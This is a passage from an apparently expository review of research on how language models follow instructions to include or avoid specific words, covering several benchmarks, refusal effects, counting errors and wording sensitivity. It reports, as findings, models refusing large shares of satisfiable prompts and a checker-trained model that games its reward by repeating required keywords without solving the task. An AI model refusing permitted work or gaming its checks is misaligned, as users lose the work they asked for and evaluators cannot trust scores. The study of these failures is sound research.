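Keyword matching may explain some of the misses. The keywords for a savings account include "FDIC insured" and "no fees", but the product description says "FDIC insurance" and "no monthly maintenance fees". A model that kept the description's wording would miss both phrases when they were required and avoid them when they were banned. All seven models had the same keywords, however, so matching could account for Claude's gap only if Claude varied the phrases more than the other models did.

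Other instructions in the prompt can also make a keyword more or less likely to appear. One of the 21 instructions is to report the product's features accurately, which makes "camera" harder to avoid. Another is to write at a set level of readability, and for most of the models, answers that met the keyword requirement were less likely to reach that level.

Answers from Llama 3.3 70B that met the keyword requirement also tended to violate the keyword ban (a correlation of −0.44 between passing the two), and Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral showed the same pattern more weakly. One would expect this if some answers contain more product vocabulary than others. The published rates are averages over prompts with 1 to 20 instructions, so they don't show how each model would handle a keyword instruction on its own.

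### Harder instructions and measured default rates

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has data that could give a clearer answer. The benchmark contains 2,475 prompts in English and Chinese, and it breaks every instruction into three parts: where in the answer to look, how to compare, and what to compare with. For example, "The second sentence must not contain *dog*" becomes a location (the second sentence), a relation ("notcontain") and a value ("dog"). An instruction to include *dog* in that sentence differs only in its relation, "contain".

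These instructions are much harder than IFEval's. OpenAI's o3 had the highest strict score of the models tested, at 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 27.8%. With scores this far below 100%, a difference between bans and requirements could be visible. But Ren and colleagues break their results down only by difficulty, number of instructions, and number of steps needed to locate the relevant text, so they don't give separate scores for "contain" and "notcontain".

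They have released the data and the checker, so other researchers could make that comparison. They would have to allow for instructions that apply to every paragraph or sentence, because the checker passes an answer only if each one complies. "Every paragraph must contain *dog*" therefore requires at least six uses in a six-paragraph answer, while "No paragraph may contain *dog*" is the same as banning the word from the whole text. A raw comparison would make models look worse at requirements partly because requirements of this kind demand more than the equivalent bans.

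*Don't Say It!* (2026) supplies the default rates that the other benchmarks lack, but only for bans. Models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words. With no ban in the prompt, 24.7% to 34.0% of descriptions avoided the listed words, depending on the model. When the prompt banned the words, the rate was 91.2% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and 97.4% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched on.

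The ban cut Gemma's failure rate from 66.0% to 8.8%, so its score can't come from the words being rare. Even a small model can suppress words it would usually write. Testing the asymmetry would take another set of prompts that ask for the same descriptions but require the words. By default, between 66% and 75% of descriptions already contain at least one of the listed words, so a model that ignored the instruction would still usually satisfy a prompt requiring only one, just as it would usually satisfy a ban on rare words.

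## What happens when many instructions apply at once

In theory, adding instructions should increase omissions of required words more than uses of banned ones. This happened in the largest test so far, though refusals may account for much of the difference.

### Required and banned words among 36 types of instruction

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and several Llama models, on a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt asks for a short text and gives 1 to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 types that range from word counts and bullet lists to logic puzzles. A filter removes combinations that no text could satisfy. Programs made all 369,753 checks.

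With eight instructions in the prompt, models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Failing one instruction was only weakly related to failing another in the same answer, so the chance of following them all shrinks roughly as if the individual chances were multiplied together. Even if a model followed each instruction 90% of the time, it would follow all eight in only 43% of answers (0.9^8).

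Instructions about words held up better than most:

| Instruction | Pass rate when alone | Average over all loads | Loss per added instruction, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Use every word in a list | 98% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Do not use digits | 99% | 83% | 3.5% |
| Do not use any word twice | 47% | 28% | 8.5% |

The top two rows are the clearest benchmark evidence for the asymmetry. Models followed the two instructions equally well when each was given alone, but as more instructions were added, compliance with the ban fell about a third as fast as compliance with the requirement. Going from 1 instruction to 12 would reduce compliance by about 35% of its starting rate for the required words and about 12% for the ban.

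The other two rows are also bans, and they declined at least as fast as the requirement, so being a ban evidently isn't enough to prevent a decline. A ban on repetition is hard to keep however many instructions apply, because ordinary prose constantly repeats words like "the".

In a smaller test, word instructions were also among the last to fail. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models up to 20 instructions at once from a pool of 22. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The category that held up best includes using "therefore" and avoiding "however", along with rules on citations and lowercase letters. Because the result covers the whole category, it doesn't show whether models avoided "however" more reliably than they used "therefore".

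### Answers that never attempt the task

A refusal such as "I can't meet all of these requirements" omits the required words and avoids the banned ones, as an empty answer does. Vasileva excluded completely empty responses but counted written refusals, and some models refused often.

GPT-5.2 failed at least one instruction on about 81% of its prompts, and roughly half of those failures were refusals, so it refused about 40% of all its prompts. The same calculation gives refusal rates of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 6% for GPT-5.5. Refusals by these three models alone make up nearly 6% of the answers from all 15 models. If those refusals contained none of the required words, they account for nearly 6 of the 10 percentage points between the two averages.

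The partial scores also suggest that many failing answers were not real attempts. Each checker gives a pass or fail and a score from 0 to 1 for partial compliance. Vasileva calls the difference between the average score and the pass rate the "comprehension-maintenance gap". For required words, the average score is 82.2% and the pass rate is 80.1%, a gap of only 2.1 points. If the score is the share of listed words that appear, the failing answers contained only about a tenth of their required words on average.

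One sample prompt asks for an essay about renewable energy that includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". If all the lists had three words, at least two thirds of the failing answers must have contained none of the required words. A model that tried to write about renewable energy and lost track of its list would be more likely to leave out one of these words than all three.

The requirement lists several words, while the ban names only one. This puts the requirement at only a small disadvantage if most failing answers missed every word on the list, because requiring a single word would then have scored nearly as badly.

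Some answers were cut off because most models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which those that reasoned at length could use up before finishing. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went up to 16,384. Stopping early may make an answer miss a required word, but it can't add a banned one.

The scoring also made bans more likely to be marked as broken in another way. The prompt told models to put the final answer between tags so that the checker could ignore everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the checker read the whole response, including any visible reasoning. If that reasoning repeated the instructions, it contained both the banned and the required words, so the checker marked the ban as broken and the requirement as met. Untagged responses make up about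 7.5% of the total, so they could explain most of the 10% of bans that failed.

The gap matters to a firm whatever its cause, because a refusal leaves out the legal phrase, as does an answer that accidentally omits it. But the gap is much weaker evidence of how well models follow each instruction when they attempt the task. Among those attempts, the two rates might be close or even reversed. Vasileva also doesn't report how often the words appear by default.

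A cleaner comparison would use models that rarely refuse. Refusals made up less than 1% of failures for the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Adding a second task

One such comparison, on a small scale, comes from Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*. Mittal combined up to five instructions from IFEval with a neutral topic, such as the history of bridges, and up to three arithmetic problems. The pass rates over all these combinations were:

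| Model | Required words | Banned words | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Llama model shows no gap, and o4-mini shows a gap of 22 points. Each type of instruction appeared in only about 60 of the 240 prompts per model, and Mittal ran the experiment once. Even so, o4-mini's gap is too large to be due to chance.

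But the choice of words could produce this result. The required and banned words came from existing IFEval prompts, while the topics came from a separate list, so a model writing a paragraph about bridges would probably rarely use those words by default. In MOSAIC, where the keywords suited the product, the same Llama model followed only 80.9% of its bans. MOSAIC's prompts contained more instructions on average, but how well the words fit the topic probably matters more.

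All three models in this experiment followed the comma ban every time. This is better evidence that models can suppress something when many instructions apply at once, because commas are so common.

Mittal also ran a larger experiment with one IFEval instruction per prompt, measuring how often models followed the instruction before and after an unrelated task was appended. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with word bans did not fall for any model. Compliance with instructions to end on a set phrase fell by 17 points for o4-mini and Llama and by 50 for DeepSeek. Each type had only six prompts, so these figures are rough.

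Mittal explains the pattern by comparing it to how people remember their intentions. The model can act on a ban at every token, but it can act on a required closing phrase only at the end, after hundreds of tokens about something else. This explanation fits closing phrases better than ordinary required words, which can go anywhere in the answer.

The failures suggest a more mundane explanation, that the models applied each instruction only to the task it came with. In one example, the prompt asked for a rap ending in "Peace!" and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, so the answer as a whole ended with the wrong words. In another, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, but used two commas when solving the arithmetic problem that followed. A person might well do the same, since the prompts introduced the new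 task with "Additionally, please also complete the following".

The comma example also shows how extra tasks can make a ban harder to follow. An added task makes the answer longer, and explanations of arithmetic tend to use different words and punctuation from creative writing.

### When two instructions contradict each other

Vasileva also tested 444 prompts that no text can satisfy, to find out which instruction models give up. Some prompts banned a letter and required a word that contains it, such as banning "e" and requiring "telephone". Models included the required word in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in 0% to 7%. Others banned digits and required a set of integers that add up to a given total. Models obeyed the digit ban in 84% to 91% of these cases and never produced the required sum.

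Vasileva derives two rules from these results, that models prioritize including something concrete over avoiding something abstract, and that they prioritize prohibitions over requirements. These rules give opposite answers to whether bans beat requirements. Both cases fit a simpler explanation, that models give up the instruction that would change their text the most. Avoiding "e" affects most English sentences, while using "telephone" affects one. Avoiding digits only means spelling numbers out, while meeting the sum requirement takes the right number of integers with the right total.

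The model may have spelled numbers out to satisfy both instructions. A text containing "seven" and "five" does contain integers that add up to twelve, but the checker only recognizes digits. If so, the result doesn't clearly show that the model favored the ban over the requirement.

The preference for the required word over the letter ban persisted when Vasileva added two, four or six compatible instructions to the contradictory pair. None of the contradictions described both requires and bans the same word, which would be the most direct comparison of the two instructions.

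In most of the 444 prompts, many instructions conflict at once, so failures can't be traced to a single pair. Across the whole set, answers complied with bans on a word 92.7% of the time and with requirements to include words 60.6% of the time. This 32-point gap may partly reflect refusals, which are reasonable when a request is impossible and which keep the ban but leave out the required words. The average partial score for required words was only 63.0%, so most of the failing answers again contained almost none of them.

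### Hundreds of required words

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called IFScale, which asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 required words. They repeated a request if the model refused, wrote a bare list of words, or produced a report that another model judged incoherent, so the remaining omissions are mostly failures to fit words into a real report.

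They took the words from the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 500 that a small model found hardest to produce. Five of the 20 models show the range of results:

| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
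| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues separated omissions from modifications, in which the model writes a related form such as "strategic" for "strategy". With 500 required words, omissions outnumbered modifications by about 6 to 1 for o3 and 35 to 1 for Llama 4 Scout. These ratios are probably somewhat too high, because the checker counts a word as a modification only if it matches at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. "Accountable" matches only the first 9 of the 14 letters in "accountability", so it would count as an omission. This is unlikely to change the overall result, since models left most of the missing words out altogether.

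Length is part of the reason models omit required words. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a keyword to include them all. It could have written a longer report, so some omissions may reflect a tendency to stop at a normal length. Avoiding banned words never requires a model to write more than it otherwise would.

IFScale has no matching test with banned words, so it can't measure the asymmetry. Avoiding these 500 words would also be hard, because they are business terms and the task is to write a business report. IFScale does show that stronger models could fit 50 or even 100 awkward words into a text with very few omissions, so an inability to produce particular words can't explain failures that appear only when the list gets long.

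This limit is much higher for newer models. Around May 2026, the AI monitoring company Arize repeated the test and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models included all 500 words. The company had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to make them fail. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

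Above these limits, some models stopped producing proper reports. GPT-5.5 sometimes apologised and left the report unfinished, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize had to remove such words from the vocabulary. If the listed words had been banned instead of required, all of these failures would count as successes because the words would be absent.

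The number of instructions is a poor measure of how hard a prompt is to follow. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words, but in Vasileva's test, once a prompt had seven instructions of mixed types, the model followed all of them less than half the time. The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because a response that included 99% of 5,000 required words would still miss 50 and fail under an all-or-nothing rule. But the tasks also differ in kind, because including a list of words means repeating the same simple action.

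Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that even a list of required words doesn't measure instruction load alone, because a longer list is also harder to fit into one coherent text. To measure load alone, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a set of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. The new word goes where the old one stood, so the model doesn't need to find a place for it. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

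In IFScale, the same model included 94% of the required words when there were 10, but only 66% when there were 50. The two tests use different words and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the difficulty lies more in finding places for the words than in keeping track of many instructions. A replacement rule combines a ban with a requirement, because the old word must go and the new one must appear in its place. A model that had trouble simply producing required words would struggle with these rules too.

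### Attempts to repair the failures

Vasileva told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing, which should help if models fail because they don't organise their work. Planning made no consistent difference compared with prompts that allowed the same number of tokens but didn't ask for a plan. Raising the token limit did help DeepSeek, with or without a plan. Its share of perfect answers now fell below 50% at five instructions rather than three, so some of its apparent failures to handle many instructions came from running out of tokens.

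Asking models to check and revise their own answers raised the share of perfect answers by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for Claude. Vasileva also let GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick try each prompt five times, counting a success if any attempt met every instruction. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would then score 67%.

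The actual gain was at most 22 to 24 points, depending on the model. It would have been 51 to 54 points if the attempts had been independent. The five texts nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. So the failures came mainly from something about the prompt, such as an awkward combination of instructions or the model's tendency to refuse it, rather than from bad luck in picking tokens. Vasileva reports these repairs for all types of instruction together, so we can't tell from them whether omissions are easier to repair than broken bans.

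Rewriting the prompt helps weaker models more. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each set of instructions into an ordered checklist, merge overlapping items, and say which instruction takes priority in a conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise for Claude Sonnet.

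In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a single sentence containing a set of everyday words. GPT-3.5 included every word in 98% of sentences when there were three words, but in only 13% when there were 15. Part of this drop occurs because a longer list gives the model more chances to miss a word. If it included or missed each word independently, its success rate per word would be about 99% with three words and 87% with 15. The model therefore did get worse at including each word, but much less than the whole-sentence figures suggest.

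Models left out some required words because they split compound words into their parts. A model given "courthouse", for example, might write about a basketball court beside a house. GPT-4 included 58% of the required compound words and 92% of the other required words.

Li and colleagues' repair method first checks which required words the answer contains. The model then writes a second text that only has to include the missing words, and merges it with the first. When a recipe required 15 ingredients, LLaMA2-7B, a small model by 2024 standards, included them all 5% of the time without this method and 98% with it. GPT-3.5 improved from 54% to 100%.

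The models could therefore write the words they had left out once the list was shorter. This repair probably works better than general self-correction because the model doesn't have to notice what it missed. A program can find a missing word with certainty and include it in the next prompt, and adding that word to the text rarely affects the words already there.

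## Asking for a word exactly once or a set number of times

An instruction to use a word exactly once tests a requirement and a limit together, with the same word in the same answer.

### One requirement in three wordings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues introduce the most controlled test, a set of experiments called WISE, in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They paired each of 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, with a keyword absent from the request. An answer passed if it contained the keyword exactly once as a whole word, regardless of capitalization.

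The instruction came in a positive wording, a direct negation ("do not") and an avoidance wording ("avoid"). Everything else stayed the same. Each model answered every prompt three times, which gives 300 answers per wording.

| Model | Positive | Direct negation | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 79.7% | 38.3% |
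| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Small | 62.3% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Average of these six | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 12.7% | 5.0% |

The main average leaves out Gemini because its saved answers in a related test were only about three words long, and the researchers couldn't rule out that their own software had lost part of them.

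Wording made almost no difference to the two Claude models in this average, while the other four fell from 74.5% with the positive wording to 24.2% with the avoidance wording. GPT-4o mini fell from 70% to 9% with the same keywords and requests. It could evidently fit most of those words into its answers, so the problem must lie in how it responded to the instruction.

Most of the failures were omissions, as the figures for all seven models show:

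| Wording | Keyword never used | Used exactly once | Used more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22.8% | 69.7% | 7.5% |
| Direct negation | 47.5% | 49.2% | 3.2% |
| Avoidance | 58.9% | 38.7% | 2.5% |

Gemini contributes to the omissions but doesn't explain the increase. Even if all its failures were omissions, the other six models would still have left the keyword out of about 14% of answers with the positive wording and 53% with the avoidance wording.

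With the positive wording, 77% of answers met the "at least once" half of the instruction and 92.5% met the "at most once" half. Default rates could explain what looks like the usual asymmetry, because the keywords would probably rarely appear in such short answers without an instruction. Zhan and colleagues don't report those rates.

The better models also kept track of how often they had used the word and stopped accordingly, since they scored far above 37%, the highest score a model could reach without keeping track.

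### Why a prohibition might cause omissions

A model told to avoid using a word any number of times other than once might partly read this as an instruction to avoid the word. It might instead not understand the instruction and just answer the question, which would usually leave the word out too. Repeated uses would become rarer in both cases. A fourth prompt with no keyword instruction would help tell these explanations apart, because if the model omitted the word more often with the instruction than without it, that would mean the wording was suppressing the word.

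A companion experiment, which set an exact word count for the whole answer, gives some support to the second explanation. With one avoidance wording, the share of answers that were too long rose from 19% to 38%, while the share that were too short barely changed. If "avoid" simply made models write less, the answers should have become shorter. Asked for five words on the capital of France, GPT-4o mini wrote "The capital of France is Paris", an ordinary six-word sentence with no sign of an attempt to meet the limit.

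Either way, the result complicates comparisons between required and banned words, because benchmarks usually phrase requirements positively and bans negatively. The harder negative wording would normally put bans at a disadvantage, but in the keyword test it also made the word appear less often, which helps models comply with a ban. Models may therefore follow bans partly because they use a word less whenever the prompt says "avoid" or "do not" near it.

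A test would need to phrase each task both positively and negatively to separate the two influences. A ban could be worded positively by asking for "dog" to appear zero times. WISE did not include bans, so it can't show how much their wording contributes.

### Length, position and familiar phrases

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* gives the exact wordings used in its word-count experiment but not in its keyword one. The baseline in the word-count experiment was "Answer using exactly N words", where N was 5, 8, 10 or 12. Models followed this instruction in 49% to 55% of answers, depending on the run.

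| Wording | Change from the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
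| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

Two of these wordings contain no negation and serve as controls, which the team ran on nine models instead of eleven. Making the instruction longer lowered the score by 6.7 points, and moving the number to the end lowered it by 18.2. In the same run, "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered it by 21.1 points, only 2.9 more than the positive wording that ends with the number. This wording also puts the number last, so "avoid" itself may account for little of the drop.

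Every wording that contains the phrase "exactly N words", including two phrased negatively, stayed within 7 points of the baseline, and every other wording lost at least 8.6 points. Models may respond best to a phrase that is common in their training data. This pattern was found after the fact in a dozen sentences, so it needs a separate test.

The best wording also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 80.7% of answers with the baseline wording and 83.0% with the avoidance wording, but only 35.7% when the number came last. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% with the baseline to 5.0% with the avoidance wording. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause of these drops, since five human annotators all agreed that "no length other than N words" meant exactly N, and the models' compliance still fell 12 points with that wording.

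The effect shrank when the target was easier. When any length from 8 to 12 words would pass, compliance was 89.4% with a positive wording, 85.8% with direct negation and 80.6% with avoidance. The team didn't run the length and position controls on keywords, so they can't show how much of the 33-point drop for keywords came from negation.

Avoidance wording helped in another test, where models had to return an answer in JSON, a structured data format, with exactly the requested fields and nothing else. Average compliance rose from 13.1% with positive wording to 16.1% with negation and 20.6% with avoidance. GPT-4o mini accounted for all of this gain, rising from 7.0% to 55.0%. DeepSeek Chat fell by about 8 points, and the other four models stayed at or near zero.

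The usual failure was an answer the checker couldn't read as JSON, for example because the model had wrapped it in formatting marks. For GPT-4o mini, at least, both results would make sense if avoidance wording led it to leave things out, since a JSON answer can pass without the wrapper but a keyword answer fails without the keyword.

The keyword result may not carry over to longer texts. The requests call for very short answers, capped at 120 tokens, which leave little room for an unrelated keyword. The models were also mostly small or inexpensive. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were tested only on word counts, but wording affected their results there too. "Use no word count except N" lowered Opus's score from 80.7% to 24.0% and that of GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off, from 63.7% to 32.3%.

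### Several counts in one answer

Many tests of higher counts are lenient. In one IFEval prompt, which Dong and colleagues give as an example, the model must write a fairy tale about a princess and a dragon that uses "replied" at least twice. Many fairy tales would meet that requirement even if the prompt didn't include it.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has a harder version. The prompt lists four keywords, and the model must use the first once, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth five times. Taken literally, this means eleven uses, with each word used exactly as often as specified. A model that used each word at the right average rate without keeping count would succeed in about 0.4% of answers.

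When the benchmark came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% overall, although many models already scored above 80% on IFEval. Scores have since risen. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

But progress has been uneven. In May, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, scored GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and three Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that most labs focus their training on skills such as coding, which does little to improve instruction following.

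These totals don't measure how well a model counts keywords, because the four-keyword instruction is one of 58 types spread over 300 prompts and only a handful of prompts can contain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the lower-scoring Claude models on IFBench but had the best average in WISE's keyword test.

### What training on checkable instructions improved

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to follow such instructions. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, checkers score them, and the training makes answers like the successful ones more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the scores changed as follows:

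| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFBench: counts | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench: format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench: words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

The count category improved least, even though the training included a simpler form of the four-keyword instruction, which asked for one keyword once and another twice. The category contains nine types of instruction, including ones about pronouns and people's names, so keyword counts may have improved by more or less than the category's 8 points. The large gain on IFEval's keyword instructions combines required words, banned words and counts, and the model had trained on the same types of instruction.

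Models did worse on IFEval when the numbers in their training prompts came from a different range than those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. So some of what the models learned was probably tied to particular numbers.

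Training on checkers alone can also produce useless answers. One prompt gave a problem about flower prices and required "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the five keywords in bold over and over and did not try to solve the problem. Requiring an exact count would have caught this repetition, whereas "at least five" has no upper limit.

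To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second score from a model trained to judge overall quality. Before any of this training, their model scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. Training without the quality score raised those results to 92.2% and 44.6%, while training with it raised them to 86.1% and about 30%. Most of the gain on IFBench's unfamiliar instructions therefore disappeared when the quality score was added, though this version may also have had less training.

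### Three ways to get a count wrong

A model asked to use the word *cat* exactly three times can fail by never using it, or by losing count and using it two or four times. It can also use the word three times and then add, "I have used the word *cat* three times", which is a fourth use.

WISE's keyword data show how often the model left out a word it was asked to use exactly once, since an answer with too few uses must have none. These omissions made up three quarters of the failures with the positive wording and 96% with the avoidance wording. The data don't show whether the model ignored the instruction, mistook it for a ban or found no place for the word.

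Losing count should be a bigger problem when the required number is higher, since models are often poor at counting even the text they are given. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), 11 models counted the words or characters in a sentence correctly at least 95% of the time when there were one or two, but less than 20% of the time when there were ten. For Chinese characters, average accuracy was 85% at three and 60% at five. To meet length limits, the paper proposes having the model write a countdown as it generates text, so that it only has to subtract one each time.

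Models also miscount in different ways. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same lists to count. Llama tended to count too low, while one Gemma model and Qwen often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. The correct number could usually be recovered from the model's internal activations, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model had lost count. Counting a finished list differs from keeping track of a word while writing, so these results are only indirect evidence about required counts.

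Reasoning before answering should help models keep count, but the evidence is mixed. On Ren and colleagues' benchmark, which includes many counting rules, four OpenAI reasoning models scored between 64.6% and 70.2%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, scored 34.9%. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 38.7%, barely more than Kimi K2, which doesn't reason first and scored 36.1%. The benchmark doesn't score keyword counts separately.

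There is little evidence on how often models repeat a required word while explaining their answers. In WISE's keyword test, 7.5% of answers repeated the word under the positive wording, so explanations can account for at most that share. To avoid counting these uses, one checker in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, removes quoted mentions of a keyword before it counts.

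Vasileva found that when a letter was banned, 70.6% of violations came in the first fifth of the answer. An answer that opens by restating the rule would break it there, but so would almost any ordinary sentence, because the banned letters were fairly common.

For most instructions, IFBench and Ren and colleagues' benchmark provide only a pass rate, which can't separate any of these causes. The number of times the model used the word helps more. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) records the size of each error when models count repeated letters, and a keyword test could do the same. If the target is three, a model that never used the word didn't start the task, but one that used it four times could have lost count or used the word again in an added comment.

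To tell those apart, a checker would need to locate the extra use. IFEval's loose score can do this roughly for exact counts. If an answer uses the word one time too many but passes when the checker deletes its first or last line, the extra use was in the deleted line. Models tend to comment on their own answers in those lines.

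## Banned words that the model is likely to use

Most benchmarks ban words that a model would rarely write anyway. To measure how well a model can suppress a word, a test has to ban one the model would otherwise probably use. Models violate these bans much more often, although some comply almost perfectly.

### Banning the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, banned the most natural answer to each of 2,500 prompts, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ___" or "You use scissors to ___ paper". One version of each prompt asks only for a one-word answer, and the other also tells the model not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

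Rana calls the word's probability without the ban its "semantic pressure". It is the sum of the probabilities of the different ways to write the word, such as "Jupiter" and "jupiter", excluding longer words that begin the same way. Because the answer is only one word long, pressure is in effect the word's default rate.

| Pressure | Number of prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
|---|---|---|
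| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or higher | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban reduced the use of even the most likely words. At a pressure of 0.8 or higher, meaning that at least 80% of answers would have used the word without the ban, it prevented roughly half of the expected violations. At pressures between 0.6 and 0.8, it prevented about two thirds. These are averages, and results for individual prompts vary widely.

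For these words, the usual pattern would almost certainly reverse, and models would follow a requirement to use them more reliably than a ban. Even a model that ignored the requirement would comply at least 80% of the time, while only 56% of answers complied with the ban.

However, the task is more restrictive than ordinary writing. The chemical symbol for gold is "Au", so a model banned from writing "Au" has no correct one-word answer. It has to break the ban or answer wrongly, so some of these failures may come from a conflict between two instructions rather than trouble suppressing the word. In a longer answer, the model could paraphrase, but it would also have more chances to use the banned word. The 43.9% is therefore a poor guide to how often bans fail in emails or essays.

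### What the ban changes inside the network

On the prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model avoided the word and by only 0.19 when it didn't. So the ban tended either to reduce the probability almost to zero or to leave the word as the most likely answer. Part of this contrast comes from how failure is defined, as Rana acknowledges, because a prompt counts as a failure when the word appears, and that usually requires a high probability.

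Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 successive layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at the current position. Rana measured how much each part raised or lowered the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability at the end.

The expected word became probable only in the late layers. From layer 22 onwards the feed-forward parts pushed towards it, and in the last three layers attention pushed against it. For high-pressure prompts with the ban, the contributions in the final layer were:

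| Outcome | Feed-forward part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed the ban | +9.66 | −1.18 |
| Model used the banned word | +12.43 | −0.78 |

Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups of prompts, so the difference comes from how the network responded to the instruction. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, the extra 2.77 logits from the feed-forward part would multiply the odds of the banned word by about 16, and the weaker resistance from attention would multiply them by only about 1.5.

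To test whether these late layers cause the failures, Rana used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. On 250 prompts, Rana copied the state at the answer position from the run without a ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time.

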